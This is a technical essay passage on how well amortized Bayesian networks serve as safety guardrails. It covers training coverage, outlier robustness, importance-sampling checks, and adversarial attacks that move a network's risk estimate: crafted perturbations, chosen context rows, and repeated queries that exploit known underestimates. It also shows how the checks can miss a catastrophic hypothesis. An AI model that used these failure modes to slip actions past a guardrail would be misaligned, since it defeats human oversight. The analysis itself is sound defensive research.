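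Networks trained with trajectory balance on a fixed training set ranked the unseen graphs well, with a rank correlation with the true rewards between 0.88 and 0.96, where 1 means a perfect ordering. A network trained to predict the rewards directly reached 0.92 to 0.98. Among the 100 unseen graphs with the highest rewards, however, the correlation for trajectory balance ranged from 0.24 to 0.86, depending on the task.

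Atanackovic and Bengio point out that a good ranking doesn't show how much total probability the unseen graphs receive. A guardrail needs that total. As with ROC-AUC, a network could understate the risk from every unseen theory without changing the ranking.

Further experiments tested whether the source of the training objects matters in practice. On the two harder tasks, some training distributions gave a poor approximation of the target even when training included every graph. Mixing in even a few uniform draws sometimes made the approximation worse. The choice of distribution had little effect on the easiest task or in tests on grids and bit sequences. In theory, every distribution with full support leads to the same optimum, but these networks didn't always get close to it.

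The rewards implied by the networks' internal estimates stayed accurate, even on unseen graphs and even when the sampled distribution was wrong. This is scientifically interesting but of limited use to a guardrail, which can already compute the reward for any single theory. The guardrail needs the network to find the right theories and weight them correctly.

### Adding outliers to the simulator

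When the likelihood is unavailable, the designer can still change the simulator. This is more drastic than drawing the same hypotheses in different proportions, because it changes the model and therefore the correct answer.

Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, began with a network that estimates the mean of a normal distribution. Adding a single value of 100 to 20 ordinary ones moved its estimate by about 4.5, roughly 20 times the posterior's standard deviation. The network still matched the exact posterior closely, even this far from its training data. The estimate moved because the assumed model has no outliers, so the 100 counts as real evidence about the mean.

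They then trained new networks on data in which each value had a 10% chance of coming from a heavier-tailed distribution. The network trained with the heaviest tails (a Cauchy distribution) learned to ignore extreme values. Those trained with lighter tails became sensitive again to the most extreme values, probably because training rarely produced such values, even though the model allowed for them. Far outliers made up 1.3% of the training values in the Cauchy case but only 0.17% and 0.05% in the two lighter-tailed cases.

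A harder test used the drift diffusion model, in which a person making a quick choice between two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. The model also includes a non-decision time, for seeing the stimulus and pressing the button, which has to be shorter than the fastest response. One accidental key press after 0.01 seconds can therefore badly distort the estimates. The standard network broke down with a single extreme outlier among 100 responses in one condition. After training with 10% Cauchy contamination, the network tolerated about 25% outliers.

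The choice of contamination mattered here too. A network trained with outliers spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds was the most resistant to very slow responses but broke down much earlier on very fast ones, which were rare in its training data. It also resisted single outliers of 20 to 25 seconds, so in this case the learned rule extended correctly beyond the contamination range.

Robustness made the networks less accurate on clean data. For the drift diffusion model, the Cauchy-trained network lost 12% to 24% of its accuracy, depending on the parameter, and its posterior variance for the non-decision time was roughly 75% larger. For the simple mean, accuracy fell by only 0.1%, although posterior variance rose by about 10%. Some of the extra variance is correct, because an analyst who thinks any response might be an accident should be less certain. Lowering the contamination rate makes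 these effects smaller but also makes the network less robust.

The robust network gave consistent results on reaction times from a real experiment, whether or not researchers had first removed the outliers. The standard network's results were inconsistent, and on the raw data it missed the well-known effect that people settle for less evidence when asked to respond quickly.

Wu and colleagues suggest letting the contamination rate vary between simulated datasets and having the network estimate it. This could reduce the loss of performance on clean data, although the rate is hard to estimate when outliers are few. Kühmichel and colleagues describe a related option in which the network receives a modelling choice, such as the width of the prior, as an extra input. The user can then compare the answers under several choices without retraining.

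### When coverage is part of the method

A training simulator can also include different kinds of mismatch between data sources. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* covers small clinical studies that borrow data from earlier ones. The earlier patients may differ in age or health, or similar patients may have had different outcomes. The simulator generates pairs of studies in which both kinds of difference range from none to severe, and the paper describes this coverage as part of the method.

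In one test, the true study effect was 1 and the studies had 100 current and 200 earlier patients. The average error (bias) was:

| Relation between the studies | Network | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients, same outcomes | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Same patients, strongly different outcomes | 0.13 | 0.66 |

The network did far better when outcomes differed and worse when the studies matched. Its advantage was smaller when the true effect was zero. In that case, its bias with strongly different outcomes was 0.33, compared with 0.66, and it overestimated the effect by at least 0.25 in all six scenarios. A claim of fivefold lower bias therefore depends on which true effect the evaluator picks.

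The paper's example with real Alzheimer's data shows more clearly that broad coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy. The network estimated the log-odds of dementia in a cohort of 376 patients, but it seems to have learned almost nothing from them. Its posterior had a standard deviation of 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the prior, and data from 376 patients should narrow the estimate considerably. The posterior mean of −1.60 was close to the observed value of −1.58, which the paper treats as recovering the cohort's risk level, but the prior was uniform between −3 and 0, so its mean was already −1.5.

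### Training on real data without knowing the answer

Widening the simulator requires the designer to imagine how real data might differ. Self-consistency training uses the real data directly. It relies on the identity that Radev and colleagues used to check their networks, that prior times likelihood divided by the posterior must be the same for every hypothesis. For a dataset x, the penalty is

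variance over h of [ln prior(h) + ln likelihood(x given h) − ln q(h given x)]

The designer adds this penalty to the ordinary loss on simulations. After three heads, the penalty is 0.15 if the network gives the biased coin a probability of 50%, 0.50 if it gives 10%, and zero if it gives the exact posterior of 31%. (These figures weight the two coins equally.) Training can therefore move the network toward 31% without anyone computing the posterior or revealing which coin was tossed.

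The penalty uses the likelihood of the raw data, so it can also reveal errors that a test on summaries misses, such as when the summary network treated the sensor reading of 50 as 10. The exact posterior there is centred four standard deviations from the network's answer, so the variance is about 16 if the hypotheses come from the network's own posterior.

This extends the uniqueness argument to real datasets that the simulator almost never produces. If the prior and likelihood are exact and the penalty covers every hypothesis, only the exact posterior has zero variance. But the penalty applies only to the datasets used in training, so the network still has to generalize to new ones.

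Trajectory balance also has to cover every hypothesis, since both methods require a constant ratio between the reward and the network's probability. In the example with three theories, the first network's ratio is 0.07 for both A and B, so its variance is zero if the designer never draws C. Drawing hypotheses only from the network's own posterior can therefore hide the theory that the network has missed.

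Self-consistency training also corrects only the network's error, not the model's. If the reading of 50 came from a faulty sensor, the penalty would train the network to treat it as accurate, while training with simulated outliers would train the network to ignore it. The designer first has to decide whether the model should allow for faulty sensors. If it does, and its likelihood is computable, the designer can combine the two remedies.

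Kühmichel and colleagues list self-consistency among the losses that can improve robustness and include it in their software, but they don't report how much it helps. The gain is less certain when a second network has to estimate the likelihood, because the two networks' errors can again cancel.

### Dividing a fixed amount of training

All these remedies draw on the same limited set of training queries. Suppose a guardrail receives two classes of query. Class A is routine and makes up 99.9% of use. Class B concerns untried actions and makes up the other 0.1%, but each nat of excess loss there does 10,000 times as much harm. Training consists of a million queries, and a class's average excess loss is 100 divided by the number of training queries it gets.

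| Training weight proportional to | Share for B | Excess loss in A | Excess loss in B | Cost per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1,000,100 |
| Frequency × cost | 90.9% | 0.0011 | 0.00011 | 2,200 |
| Square root of frequency × cost | 76.0% | 0.0004 | 0.00013 | 1,730 |

Weighting by frequency gives class B only 1,000 training queries, and nearly all of the loss comes from its rare uses. Including the severity of errors in the weights reduces the total loss by a factor of about 450. Using the square root does slightly better because extra training has diminishing returns, so the class with the most severe errors should get somewhat fewer queries. The best formula depends on how quickly errors shrink with training, which a designer would have to measure.

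The network trained with frequency-times-cost weighting is much safer, but an ordinary benchmark would rank it lower. Averaged over actual use, its excess loss is about 0.0011, more than five times the roughly 0.0002 of the network trained with frequency weighting.

The weight must depend on the query, not on the outcome. If a designer counts every catastrophe in the training data ten times because catastrophes are so harmful, a true risk of 1% becomes a reported risk of about 9%. Giving the whole query ten times the weight, whether or not a catastrophe follows, leaves the right answer at 1%.

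Training on one class may help a good deal with the other, though the example assumes it doesn't. Radev and colleagues found that, with the same number of simulations, their amortized networks were at least as accurate as methods that concentrate their simulations on a single dataset. They suggest that the networks use what they learn across the whole range of simulations to improve each answer. If that holds here, moving weight to class B would worsen the answers for class A less than the table implies. Class B would benefit from training on class A only if untried actions resemble the others.

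Many queries share class B's total, just as many safety queries share LawZero's minimum weight. If class B contains a million different queries, 760,000 random draws would miss about 47% of them.

A designer can search for queries that the network answers badly and train on those, instead of fixing the weights in advance. Suppose 100 of the million queries in class B have serious errors. Random draws find one of these about every 10,000 attempts. If one in ten of the queries that a search proposes has a serious error, training includes such queries 1,000 times as often. The designer only needs a way to recognize errors, and the self-consistency penalty provides one for some queries without a reference posterior.

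Concentrating training on queries where the network's error is high isn't always the best strategy. One of the sampling rules Atanackovic and Bengio tried drew graphs in proportion to the network's current error, which they could compute exactly. On their easiest task, uniform or reward-based sampling usually did better. They warn that on the harder tasks, the general problems of training on a fixed dataset may have hidden any differences between the rules.

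A search guided only by the size of the error can also concentrate on queries that nobody will ask or where mistakes are harmless, so its score should include how often each query is asked and how much harm a wrong answer would do. The search can find only the errors that its score detects. If neither the network nor the search includes the theory that new control software could shut down every substation at once, the self-consistency penalty can be zero for the query that the guardrail gets wrong.

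## Checking an answer at query time with importance sampling and refinement

A user who doubts the network's answer to a query can check it by running more computation on that query. The most direct check is to compare the network's output with the prior times the likelihood, which gives the correct ratio between the posterior probabilities of any two hypotheses even when the sum in Bayes' rule is intractable.

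### Importance weights and effective sample size

Suppose the network reports a 50% probability that the coin is biased after three heads, when the exact posterior is 31%. A user draws 1,000 hypotheses from the network's answer and gets 500 biased coins and 500 fair ones. Each draw then receives an importance weight:

w = prior × likelihood / network's probability

The weight is 0.0512/0.5 = 0.102 for a biased coin and 0.1125/0.5 = 0.225 for a fair one. The biased coins account for 51.2 of the total weight of 163.7, or 31.3%, which is the exact posterior probability of a biased coin.

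This works because the network draws hypothesis h with probability q(h) and the weight divides by q(h). These factors cancel, so h contributes its prior times its likelihood on average, for any q that gives h a nonzero probability. The average weight, here 0.1637, estimates the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule.

The correction costs precision, because a few draws may carry most of the weight. If each draw has variance σ² and we treat the weights as fixed, the weighted average has variance σ² Σw²/(Σw)². A plain average of m exact posterior draws has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

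effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the 1,000 coins, the effective sample size is 877. If the network had given the biased coin a probability of 1%, and ten of the 1,000 draws had been biased coins, the weighted answer would still be 31%. But each biased coin would have a weight of 5.12, compared with 0.114 for each fair coin, and the effective sample size would fall to 97.

The sample efficiency, which is the effective sample size divided by the number of draws, also bounds the network's error. With enough draws, the efficiency approaches 1/Σ(p²/q), and the negative logarithm of that limit is at least KL(p‖q), the divergence that the training loss averages over queries. If the true efficiency is 88%, the divergence on this query is therefore at most 0.13 nats, even if the query had no weight in training. But the user has only an estimate of the efficiency, computed from the network's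 own draws.

### Pareto k

If the network's distribution is too narrow, a few draws get very large weights, and the sample may not yet include the largest ones. Pareto-smoothed importance sampling fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights. Its shape parameter, k, describes how quickly larger weights become rarer. Far out in the tail, a weight ten times as large is about 10^(1/k) times as rare, which is 100 times for k = 0.5 but only 27 times for k = 0.7. The fitted distribution has infinite variance once k reaches 0.5 and an infinite mean once k reaches 1.

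For a Gaussian posterior, if the network's estimate has 80% of the correct standard deviation, the theoretical k is 0.36. If it has half, k is 0.75. An estimate that is too wide never produces very large weights, so importance sampling works much better when the estimate is too wide than when it is too narrow.

In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) accept a corrected answer if k is at most 0.7. With fewer than 2,000 draws, they lower the limit to 1 − 1/log₁₀(number of draws). By that formula, a k of 0.7 requires about 2,200 draws, 0.8 requires 100,000 and 0.9 requires ten billion, so drawing enough soon becomes impractical as k rises above 0.7. The method also replaces the largest weights with smoothed values from the fitted curve, which keeps a single draw from dominating.

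### From a quick answer to a full recomputation

Li and colleagues combine these tools in a procedure for analysing thousands of datasets with one network. Before using it, they check on simulated data that the network recovers known parameters and that its uncertainty is correct. Each real dataset then goes through up to three steps:

1. The network produces 2,000 posterior draws. The system accepts them unless the dataset's summary is farther from the centre of the simulated summaries than 95% of the simulations are.
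2. If the dataset fails that test, the system computes importance weights for the draws and accepts the corrected answer if k is at most 0.7.
3. Otherwise the system runs 2,048 short MCMC chains in parallel, starting from the network's draws, and accepts the result if the chains agree closely enough.

The tests covered four problems. The extreme-value data came from a prior twice as wide as the training prior, the regression data from the training prior, and the perception and decision data from real experiments.

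| Problem | Datasets | Settled by the network alone | Settled by reweighting | Settled by MCMC | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 52.3% | 35.7% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Yes-or-no regression | 10,000 | 95.2% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 84.6% | 14.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 90.0% | 5.5% | 3.7% | 0.8% |

The whole set took about half a day of computing, compared with an estimated ten days for running MCMC on every dataset. Most of that half day went to a few hard cases. For human decisions, running MCMC on 4.5% of the datasets took 526 of the 659 minutes.

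Reweighted answers were almost as accurate as those from MCMC. Answers accepted at the first step were less accurate, though still good for most datasets. About 89% of datasets stopped there, so the system never compared their answers with the likelihood. As with summary-space alarms in general, an ordinary-looking summary didn't guarantee a good answer, and Li and colleagues found some poor answers among the accepted ones. They recommend sending every dataset to the second step when accuracy matters most. At the speed they report, that would take about eight hours for the 15,000 decision datasets, compared with 193 hours for MCMC. A guardrail should clearly use the second step for every dataset if it can.

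### Gravitational waves

Astronomers have used importance weights to correct networks' estimates on real data. When two black holes merge, detectors on Earth record a faint signal. Astronomers use it to infer about fifteen unknowns, including the black holes' masses, spins and position in the sky. They can compute the likelihood of any proposed values, but each evaluation requires simulating a waveform.

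Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, applied a network called DINGO to 42 mergers. They drew 100,000 samples per event and weighted each one, using two waveform models. The median efficiency was 10.9% with the faster model and 4.4% with the slower one. Standard samplers would need several months per event with the slower model, while the network with importance weights took about ten hours on 64 processor cores.

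For an event called GW151012, the network's distribution for one combination of the two masses differed from an MCMC reference by 0.053 nats before weighting. After weighting, the largest difference for any unknown was 0.002 nats, about the level below which astronomers treat two results as the same.

An efficiency of 10% can result from moderate errors, because errors in many dimensions compound. If a network's bell curve is 50% too wide in one dimension, the efficiency is 83%, but if it is that much too wide in each of fifteen dimensions, the efficiency is about 6%. Dax and colleagues found that even at very low efficiency, the network's distributions for single unknowns were often accurate.

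Very low efficiencies did pick out problem cases. One event with an efficiency of 0.1% to 0.4% had an instrumental glitch in its data and may not fit either waveform model. Another, at 0.1% or less, may have been only noise. On a recording with a glitch and no signal, the efficiency was about 0.001%, which is the lowest possible value with 100,000 draws because it amounts to one effective sample. On data built to mislead the network, the efficiency was 0.006%.

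Low efficiency can also come from a weaker network. In *BilbyFlow*, Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026) analysed 38 events with a new network. The median efficiency was 7%, and 29 events exceeded their 1% target. The lowest efficiency was 0.11%, on an event where DINGO had reached 7.4%. Getting 10,000 effective samples took between 3 minutes and 35 hours, so users of such a system can't count on a quick answer. A later version of DINGO, described in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025), cut the time for 100,000 weighted samples from about an hour to between five and ten minutes.

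Importance weights correct the network's error but not the model's. Pinchbeck and colleagues added simulated signals to artificial Gaussian noise and to real detector noise. The sampling efficiencies were very similar, but with real noise the corrected posteriors were slightly overconfident in the tails because the likelihood wrongly assumes the noise is Gaussian. A glitch large enough to make the network's output inaccurate lowers the efficiency, while a subtler fault in the model may have no visible effect on it.

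### Refining the answer to one query

Importance weights correct the draws from the network's distribution. Refinement changes the distribution itself by optimizing the network's output further for the query at hand.

For the coin, the optimizer can minimize KL(q‖p), whose slope in q is

ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(0.0512/0.1125)

The sum in Bayes' rule cancels out of the last term, so the optimizer needs only the prior times the likelihood. At q = 50%, the slope is 0.79, and the optimizer lowers q until the slope reaches zero at 31.3%.

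If refinement finds the best distribution in the family, the improvement equals the amortization gap. In 2018, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud measured this gap by refitting the distribution separately for each image and comparing the result with the encoder's output. They found that the imperfect encoder was often a larger source of error than the limited family of distributions, so refinement can often remove much of the error without a more flexible family.

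Pinchbeck and colleagues propose the same step for events with low efficiency. They suggest that as few as ten optimization steps on one event might be enough, though they haven't tested this. They point out that if the user computes importance weights afterwards, a bad refinement lowers the efficiency but doesn't change the posterior that the weighted draws approach. Refinement gives up some of amortization's speed, so it makes most sense for queries that have already failed a check.

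### Calibration around the observed data

Another check needs only a simulator, not a formula for the likelihood. The usual version, simulation-based calibration, draws parameters from the prior, simulates a dataset from each, and tests whether the ranks of the true parameters among the network's posterior draws are uniformly distributed. Because this test averages over the whole prior, it can miss a fault in a small region or two faults that cancel.

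Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, apply simulation-based calibration (SBC) to one observed dataset. They draw parameters from the network's posterior for that dataset and simulate new data from each draw. For each simulation, the network computes a posterior from the observed and new data together. The ranks of the original draws within these posteriors should again be evenly distributed.

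In the coin example, suppose the network gives a 50% probability that the coin is biased after three heads, but is exact after four tosses. Half the simulated coins are then biased, and the next toss lands heads 65% of the time. The network's answer is 42% after another head and 15% after a tail, for an average of 33% over the simulated tosses. The average should be 50% because half the simulated coins are biased, so the test reveals an inconsistency.

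Säilynoja and colleagues applied the test to networks for two models of human decision-making that combine behaviour with brain measurements. Both networks passed the usual calibration test, but around two real datasets, one was badly miscalibrated for the average time people take to process what they see. The other network had a minor problem with one dataset and none with the other. In an MCMC example with a predator–prey model, the usual test suggested a problem, but the test around the real data found none.

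Repeating MCMC hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, but a network can run the test in seconds. Its training must cover datasets about twice as large as the observed one, because the test uses datasets of that size.

Correct answers always pass the test, but wrong ones can pass too, as Säilynoja and colleagues acknowledge. If the network wrongly starts from 50% but updates correctly, it answers 62% after a head and 29% after a tail. The weighted average of these answers is exactly 50%, so the network passes. The researchers consider such consistent errors very unlikely. That seems reasonable for random training errors, but less so for a network that has left out an entire possibility.

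### A peak that the network misses

Suppose the posterior for the power-grid update has two equal peaks. In one, the new software is harmless. In the other, it shuts down every substation and causes a catastrophe, so the correct risk is 50%. The network matches the harmless peak perfectly but gives the catastrophic one a probability of one in a million. 10,000 draws have only about a 1% chance of including the catastrophic peak, as with the theory that the guardrail's network dropped. In the other 99% of cases, every draw comes from the harmless peak and has the same weight. The effective sample size is then 10,000 out of 10,000, even though the true efficiency is four in a million. Pareto k detects no heavy tail in the weights, and the estimated risk is zero.

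If one draw does land in the catastrophic peak, its weight is a million times that of any other draw. The effective sample size drops to about 1, which signals a problem, but the weighted risk estimate is now 99%, which is also wrong. The user would need about 100 million draws to get 100 from that peak and estimate the risk well.

This case meets the usual theoretical condition. According to *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), weighted estimates converge if the network's distribution covers the support of the posterior. *Fast and accurate parameter estimation of high-redshift sources with the Einstein Telescope* (2025) warns that without full coverage, the estimate of the sum in Bayes' rule is biased. Coverage is complete here because one in a million isn't zero, but the estimates would converge far too slowly to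 help.

Dax and colleagues argue that training makes such omissions unlikely, because log loss heavily penalizes a network that gives too little probability to the truth. The penalty in this example is large, at 6.2 nats, but it hardly affects the average loss if the query has little or no training weight. The argument is therefore strong for mergers like those in training but weak for an untried action. Even for real mergers, they report that the network occasionally undersamples parts of the posterior, which can make both the estimated sum and its stated error too low.

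The other checks can fail in the same way. MCMC chains that start from the network's draws all begin in the harmless peak and may stay there and agree with one another. Refinement averages over draws from the current distribution, so a peak that none of them reach doesn't affect it. The calibration test simulates new data only from the harmless peak.

An independent estimate of the sum in Bayes' rule would help detect a missing part of the posterior. Missing half the posterior lowers the natural logarithm of the estimated sum by 0.69. For GW151012, Dax and colleagues compared their estimate with one from nested sampling, a slower method that doesn't use the network, and the two logarithms differed by 0.15. The network is therefore unlikely to have missed a peak containing half the posterior, unless both methods missed it.

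The user could also take some draws from the prior. If 1,000 of the 10,000 draws come from the prior, and the prior gives the region around the catastrophic peak a probability of 1%, about ten of them will land there. But this works only for problems with few unknowns. With fifteen unknowns, a peak that spans a tenth of the range of each one contains only 10⁻¹⁵ of the probability under a uniform prior.

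### When the network supplies every term

Importance weights require a computable prior and likelihood, or a reliable substitute. For gravitational waves, physical models of the waveform and noise supply the likelihood. For a simulator without a likelihood formula, the user can train another network to estimate the likelihood. But the two networks' errors can cancel, as in the earlier coin example, where both hypotheses would have a weight of 0.141, giving an efficiency of 100%.

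LawZero's Predictor would answer queries in natural language, which generally have no likelihood formula. Suppose the evidence is an unexplained fault in the logs of the new grid software, and the target is the statement that the software can shut down every substation. The Predictor could supply the prior, the likelihood and the posterior, and a user could compute importance weights from them. The table compares two Predictors that give the same wrong answer.

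| | Correct | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that it can | 5% | 5% | 0.012% |
| Probability of the fault if it can | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Probability of the fault if it can't | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Direct answer to the query | 30% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Weight if it can | 0.10 | 30 | 0.07 |
| Weight if it can't | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With Predictor A, the unequal weights reveal the error and correct the answer to 30%. This could happen in practice if training covered general questions about control software better than it covered the specific query. LawZero's averaging over the Explainer's proposals relies on a similar advantage.

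With Predictor B, the weights are equal and the efficiency is almost 100%, but the answer is still 0.1%. If the Predictor never learned that software could fail in this way, its prior and posterior will probably both be too low. The importance weights then test only whether its answers are consistent with one another.

A probability estimated outside the network can restore the check. If engineers test the software on an isolated copy of the grid and estimate the prior probability at 5%, a user can substitute that figure for Predictor B's 0.012%. The weight then rises from 0.07 to 30, and the error becomes visible. But the engineers would first have to think of testing for that failure, and many untried actions can't be tested safely or at all.

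## Inputs chosen to mislead an amortized network

An adversary deliberately looks for the guardrail mistakes that a planner can find by accident while looking for something else, such as savings. For example, a fraudster might adjust a loan application until a screening network gives it a low probability of default.

### How a small change can move the network but not the posterior

Suppose a network estimates an unknown quantity from 10,000 sensor readings, each with a standard deviation of 1. With a nearly flat prior, the exact posterior is a bell curve centred on the average reading, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The network also averages the readings but gives half of them 10% too much weight and the other half 10% too little. On ordinary data these errors nearly cancel, so the network's estimate typically differs from the exact posterior mean by 0.001. This difference is a tenth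 of the posterior's standard deviation and adds only 0.005 nats to the loss.

Now someone raises every overweighted reading by 0.5 and lowers every underweighted one by 0.5. The average stays the same, so the exact posterior doesn't change. But the network's estimate rises by 0.05, which is five posterior standard deviations, and the divergence between the network's posterior and the exact one reaches 12.5 nats. Each weight error has a tiny effect, but with this change all 10,000 of them raise the estimate.

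A simulation gap comes from the source of the data, so it affects every network trained on that simulator. The change to the sensor readings exploits the errors of one network, and it would hardly affect a network with equally large errors on different readings. But the two problems can overlap. The altered readings have a variance of about 1.25, which the simulator would almost never produce across 10,000 readings, so a check of their spread would flag them.

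### Measuring how far an attack can move the output

Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), in *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, measured how far a limited change can move a network's posterior. For an observation x, they searched for the change δ that gives

the largest KL(q(θ|x)‖q(θ|x + δ)) with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

where q is the network's output, ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and r is the limit on its size.

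This measure compares two outputs of the network, but the exact posterior may also move. In the sensor example, the total change to the readings is limited to 50. The change that moves the network's output furthest within that limit raises every reading by about 0.5, and it moves the exact posterior almost as far. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) gives conditions under which the exact posterior depends continuously on the data. Continuity rules out jumps, but a small change in the data can still move the posterior far when the measurements are precise.

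In the simplest task that Gloeckler and colleagues used, each of ten measurements is an unknown multiplied by a constant, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. By their formula, a total change of 1.05 in the measurements can move the exact posterior by about 55 nats. Most networks trained on 100,000 simulations stayed close to the theoretical limit, while those trained on 1,000 could be much more fragile. Most of the movement in the well-trained networks' posterior estimates on this task was therefore what Bayes' rule requires.

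### Attacks on neural posterior estimators

The other five tasks covered predator and prey populations, the voltage of a neuron, images of handwritten digits, and two epidemic models. Gloeckler and colleagues attacked 10,000 new observations per task and compared each attack with a random change of the same size. They set r between 0.1 and 2 times the average standard deviation of the simulated data. For the neuron, the middle of this range (r = 1) allows a total change of 18 millivolts, or about 1.3 millivolts at each of 200 time points if spread evenly. A change that small is hard to see in a plot, but it is 13 times the noise the simulator adds.

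On these five tasks, the attacks moved the networks' posteriors several orders of magnitude further than random changes did. As the attacks got stronger, the posteriors became overconfident about the wrong parameters, and their intervals contained the true ones much less often than they should. Lower coverage alone doesn't prove a network error, because an exact posterior would also miss the original parameters if an attack changed the data enough.

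Two further results suggest that the errors came from the networks. Simulations run with parameters from the attacked posteriors matched neither the original observation nor the altered one. In one example, the neuron's recording contained a single spike, but the simulations contained two. On some tasks, a comparison with MCMC also confirmed that the networks approximated the posterior badly on altered data.

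The attacks also differed greatly between networks trained for the same task, which suggests that each attack exploited a particular network's errors. But a simulation gap may have been part of the cause. In one epidemic example, the altered data showed infections rising again after almost disappearing, which the simulator can't produce.

These results matter for the uniqueness argument because the exact posterior was the training objective's only minimizer on the simulator's support. The attacks kept every value within the range of the test data, and some of the most vulnerable observations came from parameters that were common in training. Dense coverage therefore didn't ensure that a network was accurate on every nearby input.

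### Penalizing sensitivity

For a small change, the divergence is approximately

KL(q(θ|x)‖q(θ|x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀ I δ

where I is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the network's output responds to each part of the observation. If the observation is a single number and the output is a bell curve with centre m(x) and fixed standard deviation s, then I is (m′(x)/s)². Gloeckler and colleagues add the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries to the training loss, multiplied by a constant β. The network can reduce this penalty by making its centre respond less to the data or by widening its posterior.

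The defence greatly reduced the effect of attacks on all six tasks. It also worked on a model of three neurons in a crab's digestive system, with 31 unknown parameters. Without the penalty, the network was overconfident on altered recordings. With it, the posteriors were somewhat too wide but produced realistic simulations. Averaging ten networks or adding random noise to the training data barely helped.

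Training one type of network took 250 seconds with the penalty and 60 seconds without it. Training on attacked examples took 770 seconds. A third defence, which penalizes the divergence between the outputs for original and attacked data, took 2,790 seconds.

The penalty also reduces accuracy, because it discourages the network from using the data. In the sensor example, the penalty would be 1 for the exact posterior and 1.01 for the network with 10% weight errors, so nearly all of that network's penalty is for using the readings correctly. As β increases, the network's answer approaches the prior whatever the observation. Even with unlimited training data, the penalty changes which network minimizes the loss. However, Gloeckler and colleagues found a range of β where robustness improved considerably with little loss of accuracy on unaltered data, so some of the networks' fragility was unnecessary.

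*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) claims that self-consistency training avoids this trade-off. The claim is plausible for simulation gaps, but an adversary can choose a dataset that was not used in training.

### Attacks on prior-fitted networks

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on two prior-fitted networks, TabPFN v2 and the similar TabICL. The attacker knew each network's weights and context, but could change only the row to be classified, within limits such as no negative salaries. For comparison, the paper also reports attacks on XGBoost, which combines decision trees, and STG, a neural network trained separately for each task. The table gives the share of positive cases each model classified correctly before and after the strongest attack.

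| Model | Credit | Phishing links | Intensive-care survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

Both prior-fitted networks were about as fragile as XGBoost and much more fragile than STG. Accuracy is measured against the original label, which may no longer be right after the input changes. For example, changing an applicant's recorded income may also change the correct probability of default, so the drop in accuracy doesn't directly measure distance from the posterior.

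The weakness therefore persists in these larger, general-purpose models, but it isn't clear whether model size itself helps or hurts. Djilani and colleagues varied the context from 1,000 to 10,000 rows, which usually made little difference, but they didn't compare different sizes of one model. Gloeckler and colleagues found that more flexible output distributions were not clearly more or less robust.

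TabPFN does better when changes to its input aren't designed to exploit its errors. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) found that its performance stayed high when researchers added irrelevant columns or wrong labels. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared it with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight kinds of disturbance, including added noise and a poisoned context. TabPFN's average score was higher under all eight, although one of the differences could be due to chance. These results suggest that TabPFN handles messy data well, but they don't show how it responds to an attack optimized against it.

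An adversary can also mislead a network without altering any data. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes an attack that only selects which genuine, correctly labelled rows go into the context. Even an exact posterior can be wrong when data are selected this way. Suppose someone tosses a coin from the original bag twenty times and reports only three of the heads. If those three heads were the only tosses, Bayes' rule would give a 31% probability that the coin is biased. But almost any coin produces three heads in twenty tosses, so the report provides almost no evidence about bias, and the correct probability is about 10%. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody has adversarially selected the observations in their Predictor's dataset.

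### When the adversary chooses the query

The earlier bound on deployment error multiplies the excess loss by the largest ratio of λ to π. It assumes that users' queries don't depend on the network's errors. An adversary can choose λ after training, when those errors no longer change.

With a million equally weighted queries, as in the earlier example of LawZero's safety queries, a network with an excess loss of 0.0001 could answer 0.1% on 68 queries where the posterior risk is 30%. A random query has a 0.007% chance of getting one of these underestimates, but an adversary who has found one can get it every time by repeating the query. λ then puts all its weight on one query with a training weight of one in a million, so the bound allows an error of 100 nats.

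Training on successful attacks has the same weakness as training on a planner's proposals, since the adversary can search the new network for different mistakes. Protection against every choice of query requires a limit on

the largest KL(p(x)‖q(x)) over all x in S

where S is the set of queries the adversary can submit. This also limits the average error under any λ on S, including one chosen after training.

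If every query in S has positive training weight, this maximum is zero at the exact optimum and the uniqueness argument holds even against an adversary, but real training does not reach that optimum.

### Certified bounds

*Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) defines robust accuracy as the share of test points with no adversarial example within a given radius. A failed search for such an example doesn't prove that none exists, but a certificate does, usually through a calculated upper limit on how much the output can change.

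Suppose a guardrail's log-odds of harm can change by at most 2 for each unit of change in the query. If it estimates a 30% risk for some action, its log-odds would have to fall by 3.75 to get below a 1% threshold. An adversary would therefore have to change the query by at least 1.87 units to get the action approved.

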